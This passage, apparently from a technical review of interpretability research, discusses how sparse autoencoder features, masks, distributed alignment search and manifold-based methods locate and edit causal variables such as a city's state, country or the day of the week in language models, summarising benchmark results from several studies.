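Their results raise a doubt about treating the fifty groups as one variable. If State were a single variable, one rule should set it to any value, but the best combination of city, state and capital features depended mostly on the target state, and editing all three together was best on only 15% of pairs. The strengths that worked clustered around two levels, about 2.4 and 6.9 times the original activations. Setting State to Minnesota and setting it to Ohio could therefore be different operations.

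A variable also has to hold one value at a time, but sometimes several groups are active together. Patel and colleagues found an example when they ran their method on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. Given a sentence about a short film that won "the Academy Award for Best", Gemma-2-2B correctly continues with "Animated", but the graph has separate groups for several award categories, including documentaries, all active at once. If "award category" is a variable in this model, it holds several candidates with different strengths on that prompt, and a value map that picks the largest would leave out the rest.

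The fifty groups also depend on the fifty cities used to build them. Ameisen and colleagues warn that different features from the same category may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell how well a mechanism generalizes. Birardi and Paulo's Texas group contains the features active for Dallas, and their swaps don't test whether the same features would be active for Houston or El Paso.

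## Second view: name the variable first, then look for what carries it

Birardi and Paulo could treat fifty groups of features as one variable only because they had already decided that every prompt has a state as its middle step. Other researchers start with this kind of decision. They write down a causal model of the task, choose one of its variables, and search the network for whatever acts like that variable when swapped between prompts, without considering what any feature seems to mean.

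The argument for naming the variable first is that two variables can occur together on an ordinary prompt but have different effects when changed. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes such a pair. A prompt states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with "brown" as the last of four options, next to the letter D. A model could work out that the fourth option is right and then look up its letter. This would involve two variables, the answer's position and its letter. A feature active on this prompt could belong to either variable.

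A swap can separate the answer's position from its letter. Suppose the right answer is the second option on the source prompt, labeled Q, and the second option on the base prompt is labeled B. The model should then answer B if the researcher has swapped the position and Q if the researcher has swapped the letter.

A variable may also be impossible to describe in terms of text. If a model keeps a count of how often it has repeated some internal step, the features for that count might look meaningless to anyone reading the passages that activate them, even though swapping in a different count would change the output predictably.

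### Sparse features and free combination

Some interpretability researchers go further and doubt that sparse dictionaries are a good place to look for variables. Good summary variables can take their values in any combination. For example, temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas because any temperature can occur with any volume, so two numbers describe a huge range of states. Sparsity instead favours features that are rarely active together.

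Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws from those numbers alone. An autoencoder trained on the second half would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. Setting the fifty numbers suitably could make it draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none, and a list of animal features would not show this.

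The loss in a standard autoencoder explains the pressure towards such features. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length one, and represents a red circle as the sum of a colour direction $c$ and a shape direction $s$. A dictionary can rebuild this sum exactly in two ways:

$$c+s \;=\; 1\cdot c + 1\cdot s \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

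With separate features for red and circle, the activations add up to 2. With one "red circle" feature, whose direction also has length one, the activation is about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with nine combined features than with six separate ones, as long as the dictionary has room for them.

Combined features would not let us change only the colour. Take a red circle as the base and a blue square as the source. Swapping all nine features gives a blue square, and swapping only "red circle" removes the circle without making anything blue. No subset of the nine gives a blue circle when swapped.

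The usual reply is that a language model, unlike the drawing network, does a vast number of different things, roughly one at a time. A code in which everything combined freely would waste most of its capacity on states that never occur, such as the height of an animal together with the mood of a Latin verb. Sparsity between tasks is therefore real, and a dictionary that has to cover all the tasks may not have room for a thousand combined features on each, so it may learn only the few that combine.

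The objection is also stronger against single features than against groups of features. Texas and California features should exclude each other, because they represent values of one variable. State needs to combine freely with the other variables the model represents at the same point. Researchers can test whether some set of dictionary features can change one of these variables without changing the others.

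### RAVEL: change one fact about a city and keep the rest

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this test. It includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. It also includes Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, which have their own attributes.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a set of features carries a city's continent. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher sets those features to the activations they have on "Tokyo is a large city". If the features carry the continent, the model should answer "Asia". With the same swap on "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The source sentence doesn't have to ask about the continent, so the features must carry it whenever the model reads a city's name.

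The benchmark scores the two requirements separately. Let $F_A$ be the features for attribute $A$, and let $\mathrm{II}(F_A,x,x')$ be the model's answer to prompt $x$ after a swap of those features from prompt $x'$. The base prompt is about entity $E$ and the source about entity $E'$, and there are $n$ attributes:

$$\mathrm{Cause}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(F_A,x,x')=A_{E'}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(F_A,x^*,x')=A^*_{E}\big]$$

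Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. Iso is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, where $x^*$ is a prompt about that other attribute. The final score is the average of the two.

This makes 50% a poor score. An intervention that does nothing gets about 50%, because Cause is near zero and Iso is perfect on prompts the model already answers correctly. Replacing the whole activation vector changes every attribute at once, so it can't do much better. Selecting more features generally raises Cause and lowers Iso. Huang and colleagues also test on cities or prompt wordings that they held back from training, so a method can't succeed by memorizing particular examples.

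In Llama2-7B, all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. One possible reason for the trouble with country and language is that the model works out the language from the country. A swap that turned Paris into a Japanese city would then also make its people speak Japanese. A correct set of country features would get a low score, because the benchmark's causal model has no arrow from country to language. Low scores on this pair may therefore reflect an error in the benchmark's hypothesis as well as in the features.

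### One mask for a whole variable

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, too many to test every subset. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute and kept the features with large weights. But features that help predict the attribute don't necessarily affect the answer. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, instead selected features by intervention, using differential binary masking.

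The method gives every feature a number $m_i$ that training can adjust. On each pair of prompts, it sets the features to a mixture of their base activations $f_b$ and their source activations $f_s$:

$$f = (1-\sigma(m/T))\odot f_b + \sigma(m/T)\odot f_s$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Feature $i$ takes its source activation when $\sigma(m_i/T)$ is near 1 and keeps its base activation when it is near 0. Training adjusts $m$ so that the model gives the answer the causal model predicts for the swap. During training, the temperature $T$ also falls towards zero, which pushes each $\sigma(m_i/T)$ towards 0 or 1. With $m_i = 0.5$, for example, the sigmoid gives 0.62 when $T$ is 1 and 0.99 when $T$ is 0.1.

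In the invented dictionary with five features for three states, a successful mask would be 1 for T1, T2, C, N1 and N2 and 0 for everything else. With Dallas as the base and Oakland as the source, this mask sets the variable to California, as the hand-made swap did. With New York City as the source, the same mask turns on N2 instead. The researcher supplies the expected answers, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany", but never says which feature stands for which state. The mask selects one feature group for the whole variable, whereas probe prompting needed a separate group for every state.

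Like Birardi and Paulo's swaps, the mask has no value map. It copies activations from a source prompt without needing to decode the state from them.

Masks over sparse features also have a blind spot, which follows from the formula. The effect of adjusting $m_i$ on the activation of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial m_i}=\frac{1}{T}\,\sigma(m_i/T)\,\big(1-\sigma(m_i/T)\big)\,(f_{s,i}-f_{b,i})$$

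If a feature is zero on both prompts, the last factor is zero and the pair gives no information about that feature. If no training pair mentions New York, N1 and N2 may be zero on every pair, in which case training gives no signal to include them. A mask can therefore generalize to new Texan cities if T1 or T2 is active on them, but it can't be expected to generalize to a new state with its own features. The training pairs have to include the variable's values even though the researcher doesn't have to name them.

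### Distributed alignment search

DAS dispenses with the dictionary and learns its own directions. It rotates the activation vector into a new coordinate system, swaps the first few coordinates, and rotates the result back. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are the $k$ directions to swap, all perpendicular and of length one, the new activation vector is

$$h = h_b + WW^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the vectors on the base and the source. Multiplying by $WW^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen directions. DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them until the swapped model gives the answers the causal model predicts. The researcher chooses $k$, the layer and the token position.

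A two-neuron example shows why the rotation matters. Suppose a network stores two variables, $a$ and $b$, with $a+b$ in the first neuron and $a-b$ in the second. The base has $a=1$ and $b=1$, so its neurons are (2, 0). The source has $a=3$ and $b=2$, so its neurons are (5, 1). Copying the first neuron from the source into the base gives (5, 0), which sets both variables to 2.5. DAS can learn the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, along which only $a$ changes. The source minus the base is (3, 1), and its part along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding this to the base gives (4, 2), so $a$ is now 3 and $b$ is still 1.

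One subspace holds all the values of a variable such as State. Texas and California are different points in the same few dimensions, so the subspace may also capture a state that was missing from training. This may give DAS an advantage over a mask whose features each represent one value.

In their original form, both methods train only on swaps that should change the answer, so nothing stops them from changing other attributes too. Huang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the loss:

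$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A)+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*)$$

This addition raised the score of DAS in Llama2-7B from 56.5% to 60.1% on cities and other entities held back from training, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompt wordings. Without the addition, masks over neurons scored 52.2% and 49.8% on these tests, respectively. Autoencoder features chosen with the linear classifier scored 48.6% and 46.8%, no better than doing nothing.

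### How dictionary features score

Chaudhary and Geiger ran an early test of masks over dictionary features in 2024. They used GPT-2 small, a weak model even then, which needed five examples in each prompt to output facts about cities correctly. They kept the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model predicted correctly. Pairing each city with every city, including itself, gives 1,600 swaps for the country and 1,600 for the continent. They held out a fifth of these 3,200 swaps for the final test.

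Averaged over the two tasks at layer 1, DAS scored 95, masks over plain neurons scored 72, and masks over the features of OpenAI's autoencoder, the best of the four, scored 73. Two autoencoders from Apollo Research scored between 50 and 60, and one released by Joseph Bloom scored 44.

Even a score of 73 probably reflects little separation between country and continent. When the neuron mask targeted the country, 96% of country answers changed correctly, but only 46% of continent answers stayed correct. When it targeted the continent, 97% of country answers stayed correct, but only 48% of continent answers changed correctly. OpenAI's autoencoder had almost the same pattern. One would expect these results if the first mask swapped everything and the second swapped almost nothing, provided that nearly half the pairs of cities share a continent. The sizes of the neuron masks fit this reading,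 since the first covered 89% of the neurons and the second 12%.

Much of the problem with Bloom's autoencoder was poor reconstruction. GPT-2 could answer only about half of the questions when the autoencoder's output replaced the model's activations, even without swapping anything.

Mueller and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with larger models and public autoencoders. The table gives their results on cities at the best layer for each method. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions along which activations vary most. All three kinds of unit in the middle rows rely on a learned mask.

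| Units | Gemma-2-2B: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| PCA directions | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Autoencoder features beat neurons by one point in two of the six columns and trailed them by two to nine points in the others. On the country of a city, they did no better in Gemma than replacing the whole vector. They did worse on the multiple-choice task. For the position of the right answer in Gemma, DAS scored 93, neurons 84, the whole vector 77 and autoencoder features 65.

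The autoencoders in that comparison were built for general use, and better designs exist. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds and ran the RAVEL test on them, using a mask trained with the joint loss. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, did best when 40 to 200 features were active at a time, and the original ReLU design trailed the others. Scores also rose with the number of active features, up to levels well above those researchers usually choose for readability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that extreme sparsity forces several concepts into one feature, as in the "red circle" problem.

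Their supervised reference, which combined DAS with a mask, reached 0.87. In October 2026, one of the autoencoders in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reached 0.717 on the same benchmark, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. The supervised method had more parameters and trained for ten passes through the data instead of two, so part of the gap may come from the extra training.

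The mask may also contribute more to the score than the autoencoder does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest. Fully trained versions scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and a version with a frozen encoder still reached 0.63. Doing nothing scores about 0.5, so more than half of the improvement remained without a trained encoder. A learned mask with thousands of features to choose from can apparently assemble something useful even when many of them mean little.

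This may also explain why the training method introduced in *C2R* (2026) barely changed the RAVEL score. The method reduces splitting, where several narrow features replace one broad one, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. Both make features harder for people to sort, but a mask can include all the fragments of a split feature, so splitting has little effect on the score.

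Units learned without labels can also score well. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own few directions, and learns them without labels. With a learned mask on top, this method beat autoencoder features and PCA on cities by 3 to 16 points. It beat masked neurons in five of six cases and beat DAS on the continent attribute. In Llama-3.1-8B it came within two points of DAS on the remaining attributes. This suggests that the weakness of sparse autoencoders comes less from learning without labels than from the particular units they learn. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on an open competition using Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, also found substantial gains from methods that learn curved coordinates instead of straight directions. However, a more flexible search also has more ways to succeed spuriously.

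### Supervised dictionaries

Unlike an autoencoder, DAS is trained for a task specified in advance, and it produces a subspace instead of a list of features that add up to the activation vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) separated these two differences in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by using supervision to build a dictionary.

Their task has sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on three variables: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues gave each value of each variable its own vector. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

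$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=x}=\mathbb{E}[a(p)\mid \mathrm{IO}(p)=x]-\mathbb{E}[a(p)]$$

Here $a(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$, and IO, for indirect object, is the name that appears only once. The activation is roughly the overall average plus three of these vectors, one for each variable. Changing Mary to Anna means subtracting Mary's vector and adding Anna's. Unlike a mask, this dictionary has an explicit list of values, with exactly one feature for each.

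Comparing it with an autoencoder feature by feature would be unfair, since several features might together represent "Mary". Makelov and colleagues therefore let edits use any of the autoencoder's features, within a fixed limit. For each edit, they looked for one active feature to remove and one to add that would bring the result as close as possible to the activation on a prompt with the new name. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as when they inserted the activation from that prompt directly.

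They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. Without this check, an autoencoder with a feature for every combination of two names and an order, roughly 100,000 features in this task, would look perfect. Replacing one such feature would rewrite all three variables, even though the edit was supposed to change only one.

Autoencoders of the original design did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs were competitive with it. One keeps only the most active features, up to a fixed number that Makelov and colleagues set to three to match the three variables. The other separates the decision to activate a feature from how strongly to activate it. These autoencoders were trained only on sentences from the task. Autoencoders of the original design did even worse when trained on general text, so part of the success probably comes from the narrow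 training data, which is a mild form of supervision. The newer designs came closer to the supervised dictionary when the researchers picked the best-fitting features than when they picked features by how well they matched a name. Accuracy fell sharply when the features' directions were frozen at random values. This is consistent with the results for frozen autoencoders on RAVEL, because a mask there could combine many features, while an edit here could use only two.

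### The hypothesis has to come first

The main objection to this approach is that it can't find a variable that nobody has named. Masks, DAS and supervised dictionaries all need pairs of prompts and the answers the causal model predicts for them. Makelov and colleagues list this as a central limitation of their own method. They found that the choice of variables mattered a great deal, and they could build their dictionary only because earlier researchers had spent a long time working out how GPT-2 does the task.

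This approach depends on the hypothesis being right, and addition may be a case where it is wrong. Mueller and colleagues searched for a variable that holds the carried 1 in two-digit sums. In Gemma-2-2B, every method performed at chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS reached 65% at its best layer, neurons 58% and autoencoder features 55%, which they call faint signs of success. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture. The search doesn't reveal what the models do instead. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of a sum, without proposing either in advance.

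That is a good argument for using dictionaries to suggest variables, but it leaves open whether dictionary features should then carry them. A researcher could take "last digit of the sum" from an attribution graph and use DAS to find where the model stores it. In published results, this approach scores better whenever the aim is to control a variable precisely. DAS is less useful to someone who also wants to know what the variable is made of, because its directions come without descriptions.

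The search also takes a lot of computation, because DAS has to train separately at each candidate location and for several subspace sizes. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) proposes a way to find the location with less computation. It records how swapping each variable in the causal model changes the output over a set of prompt pairs, and does the same for each candidate site in the network, such as a whole layer or a block of coordinates. Optimal transport then matches variables to sites so that the total mismatch between their effects is small. A variable's weight can be spread over several sites, and irrelevant sites can go nearly unmatched. The matching doesn't require training any directions. A second round repeats it inside the layer selected in the first.

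They tested it on the multiple-choice task in Gemma-2-2B, where the two variables are the position and the letter of the right answer:

| Method | Average accuracy | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 0.896 | 510 |
| DAS at the layers chosen by PLOT | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT alone, with PCA directions | 0.861 | 68 |
| Mask over PCA directions | 0.857 | 15 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 0.756 | 15 |
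| Mask over neurons | 0.725 | 14 |

PLOT made DAS about twenty times faster, with a loss of two points. On its own, PLOT was barely more accurate than a mask over PCA directions and took more than four times as long, so it is mainly useful here for choosing the layer. Autoencoder features beat neurons on average this time, scoring higher on the letter (0.799 against 0.661) but lower on the position (0.713 against 0.788).

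A search that needs less compute makes it practical to test more hypotheses, including poor ones, but someone still has to write each causal model. Chang and colleagues suggest running the same matching over the features of a cross-layer transcoder or the nodes of an attribution graph. The matching would then select a supernode for a named variable from features that already have descriptions. Their experiments, however, cover only neurons, blocks of coordinates and PCA directions.

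## Third view: the variable is a shape that many features cover together

DAS looks for all the values of a variable in one small subspace. For some variables, the arrangement of the values within that subspace matters too. Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, Sunday leads back to Monday, and 1987 is closer to 1990 than to 1920. A model can use this order to work out which day comes four days after Monday, but a feature group that represents the days only as seven separate values doesn't capture it. Some researchers therefore treat the variable as a shape in activation space, such as a circle or a curve, and ask which dictionary features cover it.

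### When a concept needs more than one dimension

A plane in activation space may simply hold two unrelated concepts, one on each axis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore ask whether a multidimensional feature splits into simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, whose joint distribution has one of these forms:

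$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a,b)=w\,p(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,q(a,b)$$

In the form on the left, $a$ and $b$ are independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. In the form on the right, the points fall into two sets that don't overlap. In one set, which contains a share $w$ of the points, $b$ is zero and only $a$ varies. The breed of a dog would have this form if each breed had its own direction. A feature that fits neither form is irreducible.

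If a model gave each of the fifty states its own direction, State would be reducible. A continuous circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possibilities for the other under any rotation of the axes. Seven points on a circle are less clear-cut, since a straight line can always pass through two of them. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, and the mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should score high on separability and low on mixture. Days of the week in GPT-2 scored 0.95 on separability and 0.475 on mixture.

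### From similar directions to circles

Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would be active for almost every day. The sparsity penalty is lower with many directions, each active on only part of the circle. Engels and colleagues expect these directions to lie close together, so they link any two features whose directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster.

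Suppose seven features point at seven days spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 51 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. Linking every pair with a similarity above 0.5 would still group all seven, because each day links to the next. Fifty perpendicular directions for fifty states would have similarities of zero, so the same method would not link any of them.

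To see a cluster's shape, the researchers switch off all other features, rebuild the activation vectors, and plot them along the directions in which they vary most. In GPT-2, they found days, months and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found days and months. The GPT-2 clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 for irreducibility, so the scores alone would have marked them as worth inspecting. The researchers found few other shapes that they could interpret, and they don't know whether models have few of them or the method misses them.

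### Setting the day by its angle

A circle in a plot doesn't show that the model uses the circle. Engels and colleagues tested models on 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the day prompts and 10 of the month prompts correctly, so its circles were of little use for this task. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

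For these two larger models, the researchers reduced the activation vector at the day's token to its five main directions and fitted a linear map from there to a circle. The map sends day $\alpha$, numbered from 0 to 6, to the point

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha)=\big[\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big]$$

To change Monday to Friday, they wrote in the point for Friday and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. They computed that point from the formula, without using activations from any prompt about Friday. This gives the variable an explicit value map (the angle) and an explicit rule for setting its value.

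They tried every replacement on every prompt, for a total of 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months in each model. In early layers, changing the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector, and it usually worked better than replacing only the five main directions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. In Mistral, the researchers also substituted points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that the model reads the day from the angle.

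These interventions used a circle fitted to the task. Engels and colleagues also tried the plane they had found by clustering dictionary features in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a lower number means a stronger effect. The fitted circle gave −2.58 and the dictionary's plane gave −2.01. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03), while the dictionary's plane still gave −2.32. The plane, which came from features trained on general text, was apparently less specific to one layer.

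This test shows that the plane is enough to determine the day. Because it replaces the rest of the vector with an average, it doesn't show that a researcher can change the day without changing anything else the model represents at that token.

Ordinary prompts leave gaps between the points for the seven days. With phrases such as "very late on Monday", Mistral's activations move along the circle towards Tuesday, which suggests that the model can represent positions between two days.

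### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this from circles to curved surfaces in general, which they call manifolds. They describe an activation vector as a sum of points, each on the surface of its own concept:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

$S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the surface of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. If the surface is a ray from the origin, the position is a strength, and the concept is an ordinary one-dimensional feature. A circle has one degree of freedom, its angle, but spans two dimensions of activation space.

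A dictionary can represent such a surface in three ways. In capture, a small fixed set of features is active at every position and spans the surface, and the position shows in how strongly each is active. In shattering, each feature is active only on its own patch. In dilution, several features are active at each position, and the set changes gradually along the surface. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. In an invented example, a dictionary represents days in each way:

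| | Features | Active on Monday | Active on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | both, at 3.0 and 2.0 | both, at 1.1 and 2.4 |
| Shattering | 7 | number 1 | number 4 |
| Dilution | 21 | numbers 1 to 5 | numbers 10 to 14 |

The activations in the first row are $2+\cos\theta$ and $2+\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle of the day. Adding 2 keeps both positive, because feature activations can't be negative. In the last row, Tuesday would activate features 4 to 8 and so share two of them with Monday.

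All three can rebuild the activation vector accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one a dictionary uses. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if $k$ features in the dictionary exactly span the surface, the reconstruction is good, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity as high as $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, where $k$ is 2, the limit is 1/3. The seven day directions, spaced 51 degrees apart, would exceed it. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder, not the simple one an autoencoder learns.

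Tiling may also use up space in the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that, in a toy example with a circle, a larger dictionary could keep reducing its loss by dividing the circle into ever narrower pieces. The paper leaves open whether this happens in real models.

### Features that are active together and features that exclude each other

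To find the features that belong to one surface, Bhalla and colleagues look at when features are active instead of where their directions point. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active on a token and −1 if it is not. They fit the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, to the patterns of active features:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct link between features $i$ and $j$. Given the states of all other features, it is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. For example, if features for wind and rain are active together only because both accompany a feature for weather reports, their coupling would be close to zero.

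Capture gives positive couplings, because the same features are active at every position. Shattering gives negative couplings, because each position has its own feature. Dilution gives a mixture, since features for the same region are active together and features for distant regions exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues summarize a group by the average sign of its couplings, which is near 1 for capture, near −1 for shattering and in between for dilution.

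Strong negative coupling between two features suggests that they represent different values of one variable, because a variable holds only one value at a time. If the Texas and California features belonged to unrelated variables, they would sometimes be active together by chance. If they are active together far less often than that, they may be values of the same variable. The automatic methods for attribution graphs could not use this evidence. ADAG, for example, gives two neurons that never appear together the same score as two unrelated ones.

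Other statistics barely register exclusion. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on about one token in 10,000. For only two features, the coupling is

$$J=\tfrac14\ln\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens on which both are active, $p_{00}$ the share on which neither is, and the other two the shares on which only one is. Working this out for three cases gives:

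| Both features active on | Correlation | Mutual information, scaled | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 (independent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 tokens in 1,000 (usually together) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| 1 token in 1,000,000 (almost never together) | −0.01 | 0.002 | −1.2 |

The third column gives the mutual information of the two features divided by the entropy of one of them. Correlation and mutual information are close to zero in the last row because both features are inactive on almost every token. The coupling clearly distinguishes this case from independence.

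However, two features can rarely be active together without being values of one variable, as will be the case for a feature for Texan cities and one for Python code. Exclusion is also weak evidence when features are rare. If two state features are each active on one token in 100,000, they would be active together by chance on one token in 10 billion. We would expect no overlap in the 500 million tokens Bhalla and colleagues used to train their autoencoders, even if the features weren't alternatives. The method therefore suits common concepts better than a long list of states.

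After fitting the couplings, Bhalla and colleagues use a community detection algorithm to divide the features into groups with strong positive or negative couplings. They keep a group only if its activations vary mainly along a few directions, which favours shapes such as circles. If each of the fifty states had its own perpendicular direction, the activations would vary about equally along 49 directions, so a correct group for State might fail this check.

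### Forty-eight known shapes

Nobody knows the true shapes inside a language model, so Bhalla and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. They built six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed all 48 at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation vector was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these vectors. Each autoencoder used a fixed number of active features per vector, between 3 and 25.

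To measure capture, they picked as many features for each shape as it has dimensions in activation space (two for a circle, three for a sphere) and checked how well those features alone rebuilt the shape. Capture was best with about four features active, the same as the number of shapes in each vector. With fewer active, unrelated shapes shared features and each shape was shattered, while with more, redundant features covered the same regions.

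The couplings recovered the shapes even when capture had failed. With roughly 8 to 16 features active, they formed clear blocks, one for each shape, and the features in each block reproduced that shape's geometry. This range differs from the one that was best for capture. It may reflect the number of dimensions in use, since four of these shapes take up about ten dimensions on average.

The test is also easier than working with a real model. The dimensions of the 48 shapes add up to about 126, and 128 are available, so the shapes need to share few dimensions, if any. Language models have to fit far more concepts into their activation vectors.

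### Years, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then looked at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sets of sentences that vary one concept, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. The concepts included ages, colours, days and years. For many of them, the activations formed smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved an activation along the temperature curve, the model's preferred description of the weather changed gradually.

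Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and repeated the capture test. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured the share of the variation explained. The share levelled off only once the number of features was well past the number of dimensions the shape needs. The dictionaries contained the shapes, but no small fixed set of features accounted for any of them. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

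Most of the autoencoders learned some features for a year's last digit, which become active once every ten years, and others for its decade. Someone looking at a single last-digit feature might describe it as "years ending in 7" and miss that it helps to locate a point on a curve. Many of the features for days responded mainly to one day, although the boundaries between days depended on the design of the autoencoder.

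Without any labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias from one of these autoencoders. It also found a group that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Masks and DAS could not have found this group, because nobody had named it in advance. The evidence for it is the arrangement of its activations, so a researcher would still have to intervene on it to show that it acts as a variable.

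### Five ways to measure similarity

Engels and colleagues clustered features with similar directions, and Bhalla and colleagues tested whether this works in Llama. For colours, days and temperatures, they took the three features that best represent each concept and compared every pair by the cosine similarity of their directions, the probability that one is active when the other is, the correlation of their activations, their pointwise mutual information, and their Ising coupling. Ising couplings and conditional probabilities were best at linking features of the same concept and separating those of different concepts, while cosine similarity and correlation failed.

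Cosine similarity can fail because the features that span a plane in capture may be perpendicular, and features for distant parts of a shape in tiling can point in opposite directions, as Monday and Thursday did in the seven-day example. But the comparison covers only nine features. The success of conditional probability also suggests that the three features for each concept were often active together, so the comparison is a weak test for features that exclude each other.

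Clustering by direction may still be useful despite this result. Engels and colleagues needed only an unbroken chain of neighbours across the whole dictionary, not similarity between every pair of day features. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tested subspaces built from such clusters. They did clearly better than other baselines, although the clusters were very uneven in size.

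### Fifty states and a hundred years

States and years need different value maps. For states, the map only needs to pick the state whose features have the largest total activation, because the order of the states doesn't matter and there is no value halfway between Texas and California. If features for both are active, the model may be representing two places, or uncertainty about which one is meant.

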